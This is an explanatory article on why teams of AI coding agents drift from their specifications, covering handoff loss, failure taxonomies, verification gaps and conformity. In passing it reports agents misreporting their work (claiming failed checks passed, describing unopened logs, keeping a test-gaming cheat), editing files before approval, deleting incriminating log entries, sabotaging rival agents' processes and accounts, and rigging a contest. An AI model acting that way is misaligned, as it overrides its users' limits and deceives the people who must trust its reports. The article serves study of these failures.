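# Why teams of AI coding agents depart from their specifications, and why their own reviewers miss it

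## What is a team of coding agents, and what does it mean to depart from a specification?

A team of coding agents is a group of AI programs that work together on one piece of software. Typically one program plans the work, several write code, and others test or review the result before it is added to the product. The work starts from a specification, in which the person who wants the software states what it must do and which constraints it must meet. A team departs from its specification when it builds something different from what the specification describes or skips a step the person required.

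Each program is built on a language model, which takes in text and produces text in reply. On its own, the model can write a function but cannot save or run it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a model plus a "harness", ordinary code that assembles the model's input, processes its output and calls outside tools. For example, the model might request a file, which the harness opens and adds to the next input. The model then proposes an edit, and the harness makes it, runs the tests and adds any error messages to the next input. This repeats, with no person between the rounds, until the model reports that the task is finished or the loop reaches a limit. Beyond what it learned in training, the model has only the information the harness puts in its input, so if a sentence of the specification is never included, the agent can follow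 it only by guessing.

### How agents form a team

An orchestrator is the agent or program that divides the work, starts other agents, called subagents, and collects their results. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The main agent sends the subagent a message describing its job. The subagent works on the same files but keeps its own conversation, and it reports back when it has finished. It therefore starts from the orchestrator's message rather than the person's original request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, offers both subagents that start fresh and "forked" subagents that inherit the whole conversation, according to its documentation.

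*LLM-Based Agentic Systems for Software Engineering* (Tang and Runkler, 2026) lists programmer, reviewer, tester and information retriever as the common roles besides the orchestrator. Some teams have a loose hierarchy. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental mode, off by default, in which several sessions share tasks and message one another. In a stricter hierarchy, a script can contain the plan, so that fixed code, rather than Anthropic's model, decides which agent runs next.

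Designers often keep each agent's input small on purpose. In *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026) built a system called LATTE. Each worker receives only the description of its own subtask and of the subtasks directly before it. The lead agent sees a graph of all the tasks and the workers' messages, but not the full record of anyone's work. Mieczkowski and colleagues argue that this reduces errors caused by irrelevant material. Over 300 trials of five team designs, LATTE averaged 80% accuracy, against 70% for a conventional leader with workers and 74% for a team of equals. The designs also differed in many ways other than what each agent could read, so the result is better evidence for LATTE as a whole than for short inputs alone.

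Teams of agents cost more to run than single agents, and the benefit varies. According to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, teams use 3 to 10 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) as single agents for equivalent tasks. Lyu and colleagues had agents build whole programs and scored the programs with tests that the agents could not see. On randomly drawn tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. On a harder task, rebuilding a database tool, a single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol passed only 47% of the hidden tests because it stopped working once its own checks had passed. With subagents, it passed 77%. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and subagents added only 2 points. Single agents therefore also depart from specifications, and using a team sometimes brings the program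 closer to the specification.

### One task from specification to merge

A task passes through roughly the same stages whatever the product. A planner reads the specification and writes a plan, the team's own document setting out what to build and in which steps. Coding agents turn the plan into code. In an early experiment at Anthropic, for example, one agent broke a product specification into a task list, and a coding agent then built the features one at a time, leaving files so that the next session could continue the work. A tester writes tests, which are small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the output with an expected answer. A reviewer reads the change and either approves it or sends it back with comments.

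Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) calls this last loop "generator-verifier" and lists it among the most widely deployed arrangements. The loop runs until the verifier accepts the work or it reaches a maximum number of attempts. After approval, the change is merged into the main version of the code.

Two research systems from 2023 did much to establish this division of labor. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave copies of ChatGPT-3.5 the roles of a small software company, including chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester, and led them through design, coding and testing. In each subtask, two agents talked until the code stopped changing or ten rounds had passed. ChatDev passed only the resulting solution to the next phase, without the conversation that produced it, to avoid overloading the agents with text.

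*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) replaced much of the talk between agents with documents. A product manager agent turned the user's request into a requirements document, an architect turned that into a design, and a project manager divided the design into tasks. An engineer then wrote the code, and a quality-assurance engineer wrote tests for it. Hong and colleagues hoped that fixed document formats would keep information from changing as it passed from agent to agent, as it does in the telephone game. Fixed formats do make it harder to leave a whole heading blank. But the requirements document is one agent's version of the request, so a sentence that the product manager dropped would also be missing from a correctly formatted design. Review in the first versions of MetaGPT also missed certain errors, so Hong and colleagues had the engineer run the code against unit tests and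 retry up to three times.

Current teams are far larger. In 2026 Jarred Sumner used agents to translate Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, hundreds of agents worked in parallel with two reviewers on each file, and a loop of fixes then ran until the program built and passed its tests. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that Sumner split the work among four separate copies of the code, with 16 agents in each, and that every saved change went through two adversarial reviews. The first complete version still had about 1,600 compiler errors, which the agents then fixed.

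The port took eleven days from first commit to merge, and Anthropic reported that it passed 99.8% of the existing test suite. Sumner (2026) disclosed in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Anthropic owns Bun and employs the Bun team, so Anthropic is not a neutral party. But in July Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program and concluded that the port was running in production on millions of devices.

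Unlike most teams, the Bun team had an old program that served as the specification, an old counterpart to compare with each new file, and a test suite that existed before the port. A team that builds something new from a page of prose has none of these.

### Four kinds of divergence

A divergence is a difference between the specification and what the team built, or between the required process and what the team did. Four kinds of divergence are enough to sort the outcomes, though researchers have developed finer taxonomies of how agent teams fail.

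A team can leave a requirement out. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) gives the example of an agent that deals with 35 of the 50 items in a security review and declares the job done. The same article describes how the harness condenses the earlier conversation to make room in a long session, and how the summary can lose edge cases or "don't do X" constraints. A missing prohibition is especially hard to notice because it leaves no visible gap in the program.

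A team can also misread a requirement. If the specification requires a report on the last month, an agent may cover the last thirty days when the person meant the last calendar month. The report still looks right. If the wording permits both readings, the specification is partly at fault, and only the person who wrote it can say which one they meant.

Agents also make additions that nobody asked for. Qian and colleagues noticed that ChatDev's agents would add a graphical interface or make a game harder, and they regarded such extras as potentially beneficial, which they sometimes are. Every specification leaves details open that the agents have to settle in the code, but an addition becomes a divergence when it gives the software behavior that the specification neither called for nor needed. Even a harmless addition is more code that somebody has to secure and maintain.

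Finally, a team can skip a required step, such as a security scan or a person's approval before the merge. The finished code may be identical to what the team would have produced if it had followed the step. Reading the code will not reveal the omission, so finding it requires checking the record of what the agents did.

A general measure of similarity is poorly suited to finding any of these. Qian and colleagues scored consistency by converting the requirements and the code into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measuring how similar they were. ChatDev scored 0.80 and GPT-Engineer, a single-agent system, scored 0.79. Because the score compares whole texts, a program that violates one short clause would probably score about as well as one that satisfies it.

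### Individual errors and shared errors

In an invented example, a company asks a team of agents for a way to reset forgotten passwords. Its specification includes the sentence "A password-reset link works once and expires after 30 minutes." The planner shortens this to "Email the user a reset link that expires after 30 minutes," omitting the condition that the link works only once.

The coder receives the plan and writes a program that generates a long random code, stores it with the time of creation and emails the user a link containing it. When someone opens the link, the program looks up the random code, checks that no more than 30 minutes have passed and accepts a new password. It does not cancel the link afterwards, because the plan does not require it. The tester reads the program and writes tests for the behavior it finds. One checks that a 10-minute-old link works, and the other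 checks that a 31-minute-old link does not. Both tests pass. The reviewer compares the program with the plan, finds that they match and approves it. The orchestrator sees the passing tests and the approval, and merges the program.

| Step | What the agent works from | What it checks | Does it read the specification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The specification | Nothing | Yes |
| Code | The plan | That the program does what the plan describes | No |
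| Tests | The program | That the program behaves as its code suggests | No |
| Review | The program and the plan | That the two agree | No |
| Merge | The test results and the approval | That both are positive | No |

Nobody consulted the original specification after the first step. This left a security hole, because someone who finds the email within half an hour, perhaps on a shared computer, can change the password again after its owner has reset it. A test that opened the same link twice within ten minutes and expected a refusal the second time would have exposed the fault. To think of that test, the tester would have had to read the specification or know that reset links ordinarily work only once. A capable model may well know this, and the coder might even have built it in without being asked, but general knowledge doesn't help with a rule specific to one company.

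Anthropic warns about both weaknesses in this chain, saying that critical details often get lost over several handoffs and that a verifier is only as good as its criteria. The reviewer in the example had clear criteria, but they came from the plan.

The same team can catch other mistakes. Suppose the coder confuses the units, so that links expire after 30 seconds. The tester, working from the program, may well write tests that confirm the 30 seconds. But the reviewer sees "30 minutes" in the plan and 30 seconds in the program, and sends the work back. This is an individual error, meaning one that a colleague has the information to detect. Many of the faults that ChatDev's reviewers raised were individual errors. The most common, at 34.85% of the review discussions, was a method that the programmer had not implemented, often with a placeholder left in the code.

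The reusable link, by contrast, is a shared error, a mistake that two or more agents make or accept, so none of them reports it. Only the planner misrepresented the specification, but the other agents accepted the mistake when they correctly carried out their instructions.

Agents can also share an error when all of them have read the specification. Suppose the company meant the 30 minutes to start when the system sends the email, but the coder and the reviewer both think they start when the user first opens the link. The reviewer compares the program with the original sentence, word by word, and still approves it. Giving the reviewer the specification would reveal the reusable link, but it protects much less against a misreading that the reviewer and the coder share.

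## In what ways do agent teams ignore instructions and plans?

The password-reset team is a made-up example, but researchers have read the logs of many real runs to find where agents went wrong. Some teams broke instructions that every agent could read. In the study that traced individual requirements most closely, about half of the failures began earlier, during planning, when an agent overlooked or misread a requirement.

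### The MAST taxonomy

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) lists 14 ways in which teams of agents fail. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) derived it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* from traces, the full logs of what agents wrote and did during a run. Six experts first read about 150 traces from five agent systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines, and each expert spent more than 20 hours on them. The experts started without a fixed list of failures and added categories until they found no new ones in further traces.

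Three annotators then labeled the same traces independently, five in each of three rounds, and revised the definitions where they disagreed. In the final rounds they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of labels on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The 0.88 comes from few traces and from annotators who had spent about ten hours settling earlier disagreements, so people new to the definitions might agree less. Another round on two systems outside the original five gave a kappa of 0.79.

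Cemri and colleagues then had o1, an OpenAI model, label all 1,642 traces from seven systems. On traces that humans had also labeled, o1 gave the same label 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is much lower because most failures are absent from most traces, which makes chance agreement high. The two figures imply that it was about 74%. o1 missed 23% of the failures that the humans had marked, and the humans had not marked 17% of the failures that o1 reported.

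| Group | Failure mode | Share of labeled failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Losing part of the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not recognizing when to stop | 12.4% |
| Coordination between agents | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
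| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Acting against the agent's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| | Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |

System design accounts for about 44% of the labeled failures, coordination for 32% and verification for 24%. These are shares of failures, and one run can contain several, so they do not give the chance that a particular run contains a failure.

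The percentages also describe old models. The runs used GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7b, and only half involved programming. CodeLlama, the weakest coder, probably influences the totals heavily. o1 found almost seven failures per run in the 200 runs with CodeLlama, against about 2.5 per run in the 200 with Qwen. The list of failure modes is therefore likely to stay useful longer than the percentages.

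Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy may not be complete, and they do not claim that it is. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) presents a newer one with 26 detailed labels, drawn from 3,211 failed runs. A random sample of 50 runs contained every broad category but only 81% of the detailed labels, and it took 2,000 runs to find 99% of them. By that standard, 150 traces would reveal the main kinds of failure but miss some rare ones.

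### Disobeyed tasks and roles

An agent or team disobeys the task specification when it breaks a stated constraint or requirement. Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev for a standard version of Wordle, a game in which the player guesses a daily five-letter word, and ChatDev built it around a fixed list of words. When the researchers rewrote the request to rule out a fixed word bank and require a new random word each day, ChatDev still used a fixed list and introduced new errors. The rewritten request was harder than it sounds, though, because a game without its own word list has to get words from somewhere else.

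An agent disobeys its role when it acts outside its assigned job. In ChatDev, the chief product officer agent sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive agent before they had addressed all the constraints. Such breaches make up only 1.5% of the labeled failures, but ending these discussions early meant the agents lost a chance to notice a missing requirement.

Cemri and colleagues tried two changes to ChatDev, which originally completed 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%). First they rewrote the role prompts so that only senior agents could end a conversation and testers had to look for unusual cases. ChatDev then completed 11 tasks (34.4%). They also turned the workflow into a loop that ended when the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the team had dealt with every review comment, or after a maximum number of rounds. With the loop, ChatDev completed 13 tasks (40.6%).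 With so few tasks, luck could account for part of the improvement. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, the score rose from 89.6% to 90.3% with the new prompts and 91.5% with the loop.

Cemri and colleagues argue from results like these that many failures come from how people organize agents, and they conjecture that better models alone will not remove them. The remedies support the point about organization, since the model stayed the same. But better models can also help a great deal, as the newer one did on Lyu and colleagues' database task.

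### Missing and incorrect verification

MAST distinguishes checks that agents skip or leave incomplete from checks they do incorrectly. In one example of incomplete checking, ChatDev wrote a chess program that compiled and went through the review phases but had bugs that made it unusable. No agent had tested it against the rules of chess. Cemri and colleagues found that many reviewing agents checked only whether the code compiled or still contained "TODO" comments, even when prompted to be thorough.

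MetaGPT's tests for its chess program established very little. The code had movement rules only for pawns, with a comment about adding more logic where the other pieces' rules belonged. The tests for the knight, bishop, rook, queen and king each tried one permitted move and no forbidden ones, so a program that let every piece move anywhere would pass them.

Agents can also accept reports of checks that never happened. In one run of HyperAgent, a software engineering team with a planner and several specialist agents, the agent responsible for running code said its output was just an example. The planner thanked it for running the test and treated the test as passed. In another HyperAgent run, the editing agent reported a change it had not made, but the team ran a test script, which failed because the change was missing. The false report in the first run went uncorrected because the planner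 had only the other agent's message to rely on.

An agent can also reach the wrong verdict when it has the right answer. In a mathematics task, one agent checked a colleague's answer of 49 hours. It recalculated 49 itself, said that the colleague had made a calculation error, and kept its own wrong answer of 14.

Dedicated reviewers nevertheless seem to help. With GPT-4o on the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer design and coordination failures than ChatDev but 1.56 times as many verification failures. Cemri and colleagues attribute ChatDev's advantage in verification to its separate review and testing phases. In the runs with Qwen, o1 likewise found missing or incomplete verification less often in ChatDev (16 of 100 runs) than in MetaGPT (51 of 100). The two systems differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the reviewers.

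A MAST label also does not prove that the finished program was wrong. o1 found verification failures in successful runs as well as failed ones. In one small sample of MetaGPT runs, it labeled 33% of the successful runs and 17% of the failed ones as disobeying the task specification. Researchers have to check the requirements one at a time to learn how much of a specification a team fulfilled.

### Requirements lost during planning

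Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, tested agents on 50 real Python projects averaging about 2,000 lines of code. For each project, a model drafted a requirements document from the original code and people corrected it. Agents then had to build the project from that document alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the result for each requirement three times, and a requirement counted as implemented only if Gemini found it every time. On a sample of 546 requirements, Gemini agreed with individual human experts 76–84% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 78–88% of the time.

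Zeng and colleagues compared three ways of organizing the work, using the same underlying tools for each.

| Workflow | Requirements implemented, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Requirements implemented, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 43.0% | 48.5% |
| Developer, then tester | 53.5% | 45.5% |
| Designer, then developer, then tester | 32.8% | 22.6% |

Adding a tester helped the stronger model and slightly hurt the weaker one, while adding a designer hurt both badly. The developer in the three-agent team received the original requirements as well as the designer's document, so it could have noticed a missing feature. Zeng and colleagues think it treated the design as authoritative and paid less attention to the requirements, so the designer's mistakes passed into the code. They did not test this explanation directly, for example by giving the developer a human-corrected design. If they are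 right, giving every agent the specification won't stop a faulty plan unless the agents also prioritize the specification.

The researchers then took 1,000 unimplemented requirements from the Gemini 2.5 Pro runs and assigned each a root cause, which a model proposed and people refined. In 27.9% of cases, the agent had overlooked the requirement and made no attempt at it. In another 22.2%, it had misunderstood or oversimplified the requirement. A further 21.0% failed because they depended on another feature that was broken, and in 12.5% the agent had handled only the simplest case. Technical difficulty explained just 3.2%. Forgetting during a long session explained 1.9%, which suggests that most omitted requirements never entered the agent's plan. These shares cover single agents as well as teams, so they do not show how many omissions came from dividing the work.

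Poor verification accounts for only 5.7% here, far below its share in MAST. Much of the difference probably comes from the counting method. Zeng and colleagues gave each requirement one root cause, so an overlooked requirement counts as an omission even if a good test would have revealed it. The agents' tests were in fact much too easy. The programs passed 93% of the tests that the agents had written for them, but only 60% of the original projects' tests, which a separate agent had adapted to the new programs. Some of those failures may come from imperfect adaptation, but a gap this large fits the pattern of testers who confirm what the code already does.

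### Agents that each see part of the specification

A team can also fail when every agent follows its instructions. In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had two agents each write half of a Python class, for 51 classes, and measured whether the halves worked together. A class is a unit of code that combines stored data with the functions, called methods, that use it. The methods must all use the same format for that data. If one agent saves job advertisements in a list and the other writes a search that only works on a dictionary, in which each record has a key, the class will break even if each half is sensible on its own.

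Chacón Sartori deliberately made such clashes likely by instructing one agent always to use lists and the other always to use dictionaries. Neither could see the constructor, the code that sets up the shared data. Both agents ran Claude Sonnet 4 and received the specification at one of four levels of detail. The most detailed version might include an instruction to add an item to the "job_listings list," which identifies the data structure. A vaguer version would read only "Publish positions." A program then combined the agents' halves of each class and ran the tests. For comparison, a single agent with no preference for lists or dictionaries wrote each whole class and could see the constructor.

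| Specification that the agents received | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full descriptions with worked examples | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| Full descriptions without examples | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| Simplified descriptions | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| Only the methods' names and inputs | 55.8% | 24.6% |

Removing detail hurt the single agent and the pair about equally, by roughly 33 percentage points each. But the pair was about 30 points behind the single agent at every level of detail, including with the full descriptions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, produced a similar pattern.

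Part of this gap arose because the pair could not see the constructor. In a follow-up, Chacón Sartori varied who could see it and estimated that hiding it accounted for 11 to 15 points and splitting the work for 16 to 20. He takes the second figure as evidence that the difficulty comes from working independently, not from the conflicting instructions. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the two agents still had their opposing instructions in the follow-up, and agents without them might clash less often. The experiment gives good evidence that missing detail lets disagreements between agents go unnoticed, but much weaker evidence about how large the loss would be in an ordinary team.

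Chacón Sartori also tested ways to repair the damage. Two agents each wrote half of a class from the least detailed specification, and a third agent, the merger, tried to combine the halves into working code. He varied whether the merger received the full specification and whether it received a report of conflicts, which an ordinary program produced by comparing the structure of the two halves.

| What the merging agent received | Tests passed |
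|---|---|
| Bare specification | 52.7% |
| Bare specification and conflict report | 52.7% |
| Full specification | 88.9% |
| Full specification and conflict report | 82.3% |

The conflict detector's warnings were reliable at the lowest level of detail, where 29 of the 30 tasks it flagged went on to fail. But if it reports that one half uses a list and the other a dictionary, the merger still needs the full specification to know which one the person wanted. With it, the merger matched the 88.3% that a single agent scored when writing the class alone. However, the merger could rewrite anything, so it may simply have redone the single agent's work. If so, the result shows the value of giving the specification to whoever assembles the final product, but is little evidence of whether the two halves were worth writing.

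### Skipped steps and broken constraints

Tests of the finished program cannot detect skipped steps. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) looked for them in the session records of single coding agents, including some built on more recent models than those in the MAST runs. They gave each agent 16 Java scenarios, many reconstructed from interviews with programmers about their recent work. Another model played the user in each scenario twice, once as a neutral person and once as a rude one, making 32 sessions per agent. GPT-5.4 then scored each session from 0 to 100 on several measures, including the quality of the end result and compliance with instructions such as the order of steps.

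Most agents scored lower for following instructions than for the end result. In Podivilov and colleagues' own coding tool, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 94 for the end result and 75 for following instructions. DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 73 and 50, although it passed the objective checks, such as running the project's tests, in 87.5% of sessions. These are average grades, so a score of 50 does not mean the agent followed half of its instructions.

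According to the written reviews, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview skipped or merged steps, and edited files before the user had approved the change. It also reported that all checks had passed when some had failed. DeepSeek V4 Flash ignored required pauses and limits on which files to touch more often than the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro did, but it finished more of the work within the time allowed. Disobeying instructions can therefore raise an agent's score, at least on a measure that counts only finished tasks.

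Following the procedure is also different from meeting the request. GPT-5.5 was often better than Opus 4.7 at following the prescribed steps and waiting for confirmation, while Opus met more of the requirements. A model made all of these judgments, and Podivilov and colleagues have not yet formally compared its scores with human ones. When they had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same pairs of sessions, the two picked different winners in 23% of comparisons.

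*ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks in existing projects, turns the constraints on each task into a checklist. It tests ten models in 19 combinations of model and surrounding software. The best combination satisfied every item in only 19.0% of tasks, and it scored 43.6% on the benchmark's measure of completing tasks under their constraints. Satisfying every item is a strict standard, since a system that met each of ten constraints 85% of the time, independently, would meet all ten in only about 20% of tasks, but a person who sets ten constraints usually wants all of them met. Compliance also varied with the pairing of model and software, so the same model may follow constraints more closely in one tool than in another.

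### What a hierarchy changed

One response to agents that ignore instructions is to put another agent in charge of them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with groups of 10 to 80 Claude agents. Anthropic asked each group to build a text-based, open-world fantasy game playable in a web browser, and let it work for 12 hours. Every agent had its own virtual computer, and each group shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic told some groups only to form teams and cooperate. It gave others a list of teams to form, such as programmers, artistic directors and play testers. In the remaining groups, it named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from that agent.

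All the groups produced bad games that did not run at human speed, had incomprehensible interfaces and were very hard to learn. A game that people cannot comfortably play fails a request for a playable game, even if nobody specified the right speed. Neither the assigned roles nor the chief executive made much difference. Anthropic's explanation is that the models have poor taste in games and need a lot of human direction. If so, a chief executive running on the same model would have the same poor taste.

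The groups did work together differently depending on the model. In groups of 80, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) and merged few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents running Claude Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of their changes. Anthropic averaged the merging figures over the three kinds of instruction, so they don't show whether the chief executive had some smaller effect on coordination. The games were poor in every case, even when the agents merged most of their changes.

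A leader can also act only on what the other agents pass on. Anthropic tested this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four shared favored the wrong option, while facts held by individual agents showed that the other was better. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running other models did so only 17–36% of the time, worse than chance, because the shared facts led them to the wrong answer. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The tasks did not involve programming, but a coding team is in the same position when only one agent has read an important clause of the specification.

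Agents at the top of a hierarchy lose information too. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a parliamentary inquiry and found that the agents writing the final report dropped both of a witness's stated limitations from 20–65% of the claims they cited, depending on the model. The planner in the password-reset example made the same kind of cut when it shortened the sentence about the link.

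In another of Anthropic's experiments, the agents had no leader and their instructions could not all be satisfied. Each of three copies of the same model was told to translate the same Python program into a different language, and at first none knew about the others. Anthropic ran this 120 times for each model. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began shutting down one another's processes and locking one another's accounts. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. In several, the agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up their translations. The agent working in Rust had looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favor Rust. The contest left two of the three instructions unfulfilled, and no person had chosen between them. In other truces, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict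 and asked a human to step in.

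## How does one agent's mistake become the whole team's?

One agent's mistake becomes the team's when the other agents build on it or agree to it. In the password-reset example, the planner left out a clause, and every later agent worked from the plan. In other teams, an agent that has the right answer gives it up because its teammates agree on a wrong one. Agents can also make the same mistake without any contact, but this section covers errors that spread through what agents tell one another.

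### What a handoff loses

In most handoffs, one agent gives another a summary, and the receiving agent often never sees the source. It cannot tell what the writer left out or toned down, so it assumes the summary is complete and accurate.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, followed single requirements through this process. In one of their cases, a team has to send out a redacted summary about a vendor before a deadline:

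1. A reviewing agent reads the full policy and correctly reports that sharing the summary outside the company requires a security review, and that the approval is missing.
2. Another agent writes the handoff. It mentions the approval but calls it a formality that can follow later and should not hold up the deadline.
3. The executing agent sees the handoff but not the policy. It acknowledges that the approval is missing and sends the summary anyway.

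The missing approval is still there at every step, so a search for dropped topics would find nothing wrong. Only its consequence has gone.

Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 episodes in which the reviewer had correctly identified the problem. When the handoff carried the full finding (that work must stop, what is missing, who can supply it and what to do in the meantime), the executor never took a forbidden action. When the handoff left the matter to someone else, the requirement was weakened in 76.7% of cases and the executor took a forbidden action in 60.8%. Summarizing over several steps weakened 97.2% of the requirements but led to forbidden actions in only 31.9% of cases. The researchers also replayed 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, with the full finding restored, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero.

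These rates do not estimate how often ordinary handoffs fail. The tasks were synthetic, and the researchers chose kinds of handoff they expected to weaken a requirement. They also told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for mere caveats. When they told it to check for authorization instead, it took a forbidden action in only 1.6% of replays of the same handoffs. A careful receiver can therefore make up for a poor handoff, at least when the handoff still mentions the subject.

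Summaries can add rules as well as weaken them. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for restrictions and permissions that agents had written into handoff summaries without support in the record. Of the summaries written by two open-weight models (models that anyone can download), 1.2% and 2.4% contained an unsupported restriction, and 0.1% and 1.3% contained an unsupported permission. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the AI readers that confirmed these cases read only summaries that an automatic rule had flagged. Most of the invented restrictions Chu traced began as the agent's own reasoning that an action needed approval, which became a rule in the next session.

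The damage grows when agents summarize summaries. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested agents in 56 artificial worlds whose rules they had to work out, and graded their notes fact by fact. Most of the information loss came when an agent summarized an earlier summary instead of the evidence. An agent in a long session does this whenever it condenses a conversation it has already condensed.

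*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) had models build complete AI applications for simulated business users. In the researchers' own setup, an orchestrator talked to the user, and a coding subagent saw only the orchestrator's written instructions. In about 10% of builds, the exact names of the application's input and output fields were lost between the user and the subagent. A program that uses the wrong field names can fail even if its logic is right. This problem did not affect the strongest models but was worse for weaker ones, which struggle with long inputs.

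### Trust in supplied material

A handoff can be complete but wrong, and the receiver then has to notice the error. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 decision problems outside software. A main agent had to judge three candidates from records that other agents held. In one version of each problem, another agent's first reply was plausible but concerned the wrong place, period or definition. For instance, if the main agent asked about a clearance in March, the reply might describe a failed clearance in April. The main agent could get the right record by asking again.

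When their colleagues were reliable, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 98.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 5 solved 96.7%. When one colleague gave a misleading reply, Opus 5 still solved 90.7%, but Sol fell to 45.8%. In more than half of these episodes, Sol never asked a corrective question. Pressure from a majority cannot explain the drop, because only one colleague had supplied the wrong record and nobody had endorsed it. Since the two models did about equally well with good information, the gap seems to come from how readily they check what they receive.

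Checking does not always lead to a correction, though. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had models take over sessions in which a weaker model had already done something wrong. Five leading models failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the final code still contained the earlier model's cheat. In one task, the weaker model had added a line that returned a wrong answer for a single input so that the code would pass a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 described the test as a typo, but kept the line and reported that all tests passed. GPT-6 Astra deleted the line and left the faulty test failing.

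An agent may also vouch for work it has not looked at. In another of Wu and colleagues' tasks, each teammate submitted a branch of the code with a test log, and one teammate had deleted log entries that revealed a forbidden change to the tests. The model under test had to review all the logs. Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 never gave a false all-clear with one or four teammates, but gave one in 21% of runs with eight teammates and 74% with sixteen. In one run, Opus opened four of the sixteen logs and then described the contents of all sixteen. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol opened all sixteen every time. The leading models reported the deletion whenever they opened the altered log, so the error got through because of the amount of work, not because it was hard to see.

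### Conformity to a majority

Conformity means giving up one's own answer because others agree on a different one. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, measured conformity toward both correct and wrong answers. A model first answered a multiple-choice question alone, then saw the answers of six simulated peers, without reasons, and answered again. In the baseline condition, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

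When all six peers agreed on the same wrong answer, the share of initially correct answers that became wrong rose from 15.6% to 62.9%. When all six gave the correct answer, the share of initially wrong answers that became correct rose only from 32.7% to 51.5%. Qu and colleagues suggest that an answer alone may be enough to raise doubt but not enough to help a model solve a problem it has failed. They also suggest that the questions a model got wrong at first are probably harder.

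The comparison also depends on the baseline, because even the divided peers favored the correct answer by three votes to one over any rival, which gave models that started out wrong a good hint. The difference is much smaller if one compares the final levels instead of the increases. Unanimous peers who were wrong overturned 62.9% of the models' correct answers, and unanimous peers who were right corrected 51.5% of the wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four small open-weight models in the study, followed unanimous peers in almost every case, whether they were wrong (95.5%) or right (98.2%).

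Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested whether a model's tendency to adopt its peers' wrong answers depends on who the peers are. They gave 12 open-weight models nine tasks and counted only questions that the model had answered correctly alone. When seven scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models adopted it 13.3% of the time. This rose to 16.7% when labels placed the peers in the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when labels placed them in another group. Even meaningless labels had an effect, with a model assigned to "Group Blue" following a wrong majority from "Group Green" only 4.2% of the time.

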